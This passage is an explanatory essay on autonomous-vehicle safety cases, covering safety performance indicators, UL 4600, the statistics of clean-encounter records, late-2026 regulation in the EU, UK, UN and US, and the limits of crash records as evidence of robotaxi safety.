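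Even a complete list of scenarios would have missed the San Francisco backlog, because each scenario contains one automated car and the failure could only occur with hundreds. Van Lamsweerde's obstacle analysis is better suited to this problem. Developers would negate the assumption "an agent answers within a few seconds" and look for events that could make many cars send requests at once. A power cut is one of the first they would find. They could then simulate the whole fleet in a district without power, send the requests to the agents actually on shift and measure how long the cars stand in the road.

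## The safety case: what developers must write down and keep checking

Developers may write down an assumption such as "an agent answers within a few seconds" and then go years without checking whether it is still true. A safety case records such assumptions in a fixed place. It divides the broad claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe into smaller claims, and links each to an argument, evidence and the assumptions behind the argument.

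### One claim, taken apart

Koopman (2021) gives the example claim "System avoids pedestrians". The argument for it is that the car detects people and manoeuvres to avoid them. That argument depends on smaller claims: the car detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around those it has detected, and stops if it cannot manoeuvre. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, such as tests, analyses or simulations.

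For the zebra crossing, a more detailed fragment with invented figures might read:

- **Claim:** within its ODD, the car fails to yield to a pedestrian at a marked crossing in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters.
- **Argument:** the car locates every crossing, recognises who wants to cross, approaches slowly enough to stop, and waits until the person is clear of its path.
- **Evidence:** a lawyer's review of the rules, simulations of people stepping out at different points, braking tests on a wet track, and 3,000 recorded encounters without a violation.
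- **Trade-off:** up to 1 in 20 stops may be needless. The safety board accepted this figure to avoid missing people who hesitate at the kerb.

The argument also depends on assumptions about the map, the pedestrians, the road and other drivers. Each needs an indicator that can contradict it.

| Assumption | Indicator from the fleet | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The map contains every marked crossing | Crossings that the cameras detect but the map lacks | Any |
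| The software recognises the intention to cross before people step out | Pedestrians who enter the road without a prior prediction that they would | More than 1 in 500 |
| The road allows braking at 5 m/s² | Braking achieved at the moment the wheels start to slip | Below 5 m/s² |
| Drivers behind can stop when the car yields | Following cars that come within a second of hitting it | More than 1 in 2,000 stops |

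The second indicator counts surprises whatever their cause, so it could have exposed the flaw in the first set of rules that Salem's group wrote for the zebra crossing, even if nobody had thought of a pedestrian beside the stripes. However, it can only count surprises after they have happened on a real road.

An indicator also has to catch mistakes that the car misses. If the software never detects a pedestrian, the car's log will show it driving over an empty crossing. Developers therefore need a second source of information, such as another sensor or a slower, more accurate analysis of the recordings. In Austin, the school district's bus cameras provided one.

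### Indicators in UL 4600

The safety organisation UL publishes UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that centres on the safety case. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard covers how to construct the case, along with risk analysis, testing, data integrity and the product's life cycle. It also requires developers to use safety performance indicators to check the case continuously. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains why a check at release is not enough. Developers keep updating complex software in short cycles, and the environment changes in ways they did not foresee, so a valid case may become invalid within months.

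The standard defines these indicators broadly, as performance metrics specifically related to safety. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Koopman narrows the definition to metrics with a threshold tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Total miles driven would not qualify on its own, because no number of miles could show that a claim is false.

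Indicators can be lagging or leading. Collisions are a lagging indicator, since the harm has already happened. One leading indicator is how often a single sensor channel fails to detect a pedestrian. If the camera misses someone whom the lidar detects, the car still yields and nobody notices the miss. But if the safety case assumes that the camera misses 1 person in 1,000 and it actually misses 1 in 100, the protection against both sensors missing the same person is much weaker than the developers calculated.

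Regulators are testing which leading indicators relate to crashes. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a European Commission paper from October that used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These scores are good for general measures, but neither measure would necessarily flag a robotaxi that drives slowly past a stopped school bus in an empty lane. Developers therefore still need indicators for their particular requirements.

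UL 4600 deliberately leaves out pass or fail criteria, acceptable levels of risk and any requirements for the ethical aspects of a product's behaviour. A developer could meet the standard with a well-argued safety case for a trade-off that most pedestrians would reject. Pedestrians could at least see the trade-off if they were allowed to read the case.

### What 3,000 clean encounters prove

The evidence in the fragment includes 3,000 encounters without a violation. Let p be the chance that the car fails to yield in one encounter. If the encounters are independent, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with the record, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

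**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With n = 3,000, the bound is 1 in 1,000, so the record only just supports the claim. The true rate may be far lower, but these data cannot show it.

Every violation raises the number of encounters the developers need to support the same claim:

| Violations observed | Encounters needed to support "less than 1 in 1,000" |
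|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

ISO 21448 uses the closely related Poisson distribution in its worked example of an automatic emergency brake. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that this choice assumes that events are independent, that they practically never coincide, and that their expected number grows in proportion to the amount of driving. A robotaxi company routinely breaks these assumptions.

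A software release can change p. Suppose the fleet recorded 2,900 of its clean encounters with the old software and 100 with the new. The 100 encounters alone support only a rate below about 3 per cent for the new software. To count the older encounters as well, the developers have to argue that the release did not affect how the car yields. Waymo's earlier record at school buses was not a reliable guide to its cars' behaviour after its August 2025 release.

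A new city changes the mix of encounters even if the software stays the same. For example, a car might fail once in 20 times at crossings with a tram stop in the middle of the road, and never elsewhere. If such crossings make up 0.2 per cent of encounters in the first city, the overall failure rate there is 1 in 10,000, and the car has a 74 per cent chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a failure. If they make up 5 per cent in the second city, the rate there is 1 in 400, which is two and a half times the limit in the claim. A record without failures in the first city therefore does not show that the car will meet the limit in the second.

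Encounters at the same crossing may also not be fully independent. If the 3,000 took place at 30 crossings, 100 at each, and the layout of the crossing largely determines whether the car yields, the developers have tested closer to 30 cases than 3,000. The record would then be consistent with the car failing at up to about 10 per cent of other crossings.

Road data is still useful. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the amount of test driving and concluded that all of them had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road data. But if developers derive the required test distance for a highly automated system in the same way as for driver assistance, it is too long to drive before release. Much of the checking therefore has to happen after release, which makes the alarms important.

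A well-chosen alarm can detect a bad release quickly. If a fleet has 3,500 crossing encounters a week and a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an alarm set at three violations in one week would go off by chance about once in three and a half years. If a bad release raises the failure rate to 1 in 500, the alarm has a 97 per cent chance of going off within the first week. The fleet would still fail to yield to an average of seven people that week, so developers have good reason to install a release in a few cars first.

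### What the law requires in late 2026

Legislators have largely adopted the idea that manufacturers should argue for the safety of their own systems. They differ on who checks the argument, and most of the new rules do not yet apply.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Standard of safety | Who can examine the assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | The manufacturer's own acceptance criteria | The approval authority |
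| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Enacted; its safety principles were still a draft in September | A careful and competent human driver | The government bodies that authorise and monitor vehicles |
| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | No unreasonable risk; a competent and careful human driver | The approval authority |
| US federal law | No performance standard for ADS; rulemaking began in March | No unreasonable risk, mostly enforced through recalls | NHTSA, mainly when it investigates or considers an exemption |

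Under the EU regulation, manufacturers set the acceptance criteria they must meet and, as Salem and colleagues quote it, derive their validation targets from those criteria. But the regulation's recitals also provide for criteria to assess whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant scenarios, hazards and risks, and for reports to the authorities on vehicles in use. An official who reads the safety concept closely could ask why it omits, for example, hidden pedestrians.

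The British Act requires the government to issue a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for road safety to improve overall. According to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the draft covers obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, behaving predictably, staying within defined limits and protecting vulnerable road users. ITS UK, an association for transport technology, supports the draft as a foundation. The Act also makes it an offence to withhold certain safety information from the authorities, which gives a company a reason to disclose an assumption it knows to be doubtful.

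The UN's vehicle forum adopted two parallel texts on 24 June 2026. Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve a vehicle before sale, and Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. UN News expected both to enter into force in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). But under the United Nations' formal notice (2026), Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because countries have six months from 30 July to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

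Both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This goes well beyond UN Regulation 157 and its table of following distances, but it leaves the hard choices to the manufacturer. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, noted that the draft required vehicles to react properly to priority vehicles, avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic, obey traffic rules and prevent collisions. Listing these aims does not settle which should give way when they conflict. Waymo's software was pursuing some of them when it drove past stopped school buses.

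Officials are already working on gaps in the text. A British paper from September, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. Another paper proposed considering new requirements for what an ADS does when the remote support it expects does not arrive, as happened during San Francisco's power cut.

The United States voted for the UN texts, but the vote did not change American law, and no federal rule requires a safety case for a robotaxi. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a rulemaking on performance requirements for automated driving systems that the agency began on 10 March. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the requirements would govern how the vehicles behave on the road, which federal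 regulators have mostly left to the states. On 3 September, the US Department of Transportation promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*.

Other federal routes to a safety case are voluntary or unfinished. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that in June NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme on safety and transparency. The agency is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and behaviour after a crash, and is taking comments until July 2027. A House committee has passed a bill that would require manufacturer-led safety cases, but only for automated trucks, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

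American law may lead NHTSA to write a different kind of rule, because federal vehicle standards must be objective and include objective test procedures. A test could require the car to stay behind a stopped school bus until the signals are off, and any laboratory could repeat it. Such a test would leave developers much less room for argument than a safety case does. But it would cover only the situations that regulators had thought of, whereas a safety case can at least include the developer's own doubts.

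Consumer Reports supports safety cases but warns that they could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless someone independent evaluates them. This risk is serious because the people who write a safety case usually share its assumptions and may also have a stake in the launch date.

None of these rules requires a manufacturer to publish its assumptions or trade-offs. The European, British and UN systems let an authority examine them, which is better than reconstructing them after a crash. But residents of a city where the cars operate have no right to learn that a company accepted, for instance, one failure to yield in 1,000 encounters. Companies may prefer not to disclose such figures, since a lawyer could cite them in court.

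### What companies publish and auditors examine

Waymo and the truck developer Aurora have published the structure of their safety cases. Waymo's 2023 paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* explains how the company decides that no unreasonable risk remains. Aurora's framework divides the claim that its trucks are acceptably safe into five narrower claims: that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Outsiders can learn from these documents what kinds of evidence the companies collect, but not how long a car waits at a school bus, which assumption justifies the wait, or which indicator, at what value, would make the company stop its fleet.

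Waymo also reports that TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, has audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. Such an audit can establish that a company has a sound process and follows it. The UN rules similarly require audited safety management systems. But an auditor could find every process in order without coming across a question about an individual requirement, such as whether one "No" from a remote agent should be enough to send a car past a bus.

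Exponent's partly redacted report on the Cruise crash is still the most detailed outside examination of a robotaxi's behaviour rules, but it came only after the harm had happened.

### Whether a good crash record is enough

Many people in the industry would answer that the crash record matters more than any of this paperwork, and they have good reasons. Nobody can write a complete specification for an open environment, and a well-documented car that hits people is worse than a poorly documented one that doesn't. A crash record also reflects harm from every cause, including flaws that no analyst imagined.

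Waymo's safety record is very good. In *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared its driverless cars with human benchmarks over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries, 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. The researchers work at Waymo, but differences this large would remain even if the benchmarks contained considerable error.

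The comparison does not yet show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than the US average of roughly one road death for every 80 to 90 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is below that average, and more if anyone dies. The comparison also ended seven months before the release that caused Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses.

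A larger problem is that an average can hide a repeated, foreseeable failure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robotaxi fleet has 80 injury crashes in a year and human drivers would have 400 over the same distance, which makes the fleet 80 per cent safer. Suppose a flaw also causes the fleet to injure two children a year at school buses, where human drivers would have injured one every five years. The fleet is then ten times as dangerous as human drivers at school buses, but its overall advantage falls only to 79.5 per cent, a change too small to detect statistically.

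Some flaws don't show up in crash records. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus conflict when it filed the recall, and none from the closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026. A company that judged its software only by crashes would have found nothing to repair until a child or road worker was injured. Engineers could find such flaws earlier by counting illegal passes and incidents involving closed lanes.

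Defenders of the record can reply that every month of delay also means more deaths, if robotaxis really prevent four injuries in five. That is a strong reason to allow a fleet on the road before its specification is perfect. A known flaw still needs a response, because fixing it, or parking the cars for two hours on school days, gives up very little of the benefit. The overall record helps in deciding whether to have the fleet, but a recurring failure calls for a separate decision about the behaviour involved. The British Act in effect requires both that the driver meet a benchmark and that safety improve overall.

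American law is less consistent. A manufacturer can seek an exemption from vehicle standards by showing an "overall safety level" at least equal to that of other vehicles. But NHTSA also pursues individual defects regardless of a vehicle's overall safety, as it did with Tesla's rolling stops, which had caused no known crash. Consumer Reports objects to using broad findings of overall safety in place of enforceable standards.

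Better data would narrow the disagreement. Between mid-June and the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving ADS. Its follow-up on these and on reports about driver assistance prompted seven recalls by July 2026. The reports are therefore useful for finding defects, but much less so for calculating rates. Consumer Reports wants companies to add the miles driven, any departure from the ODD and any use of remote assistance.
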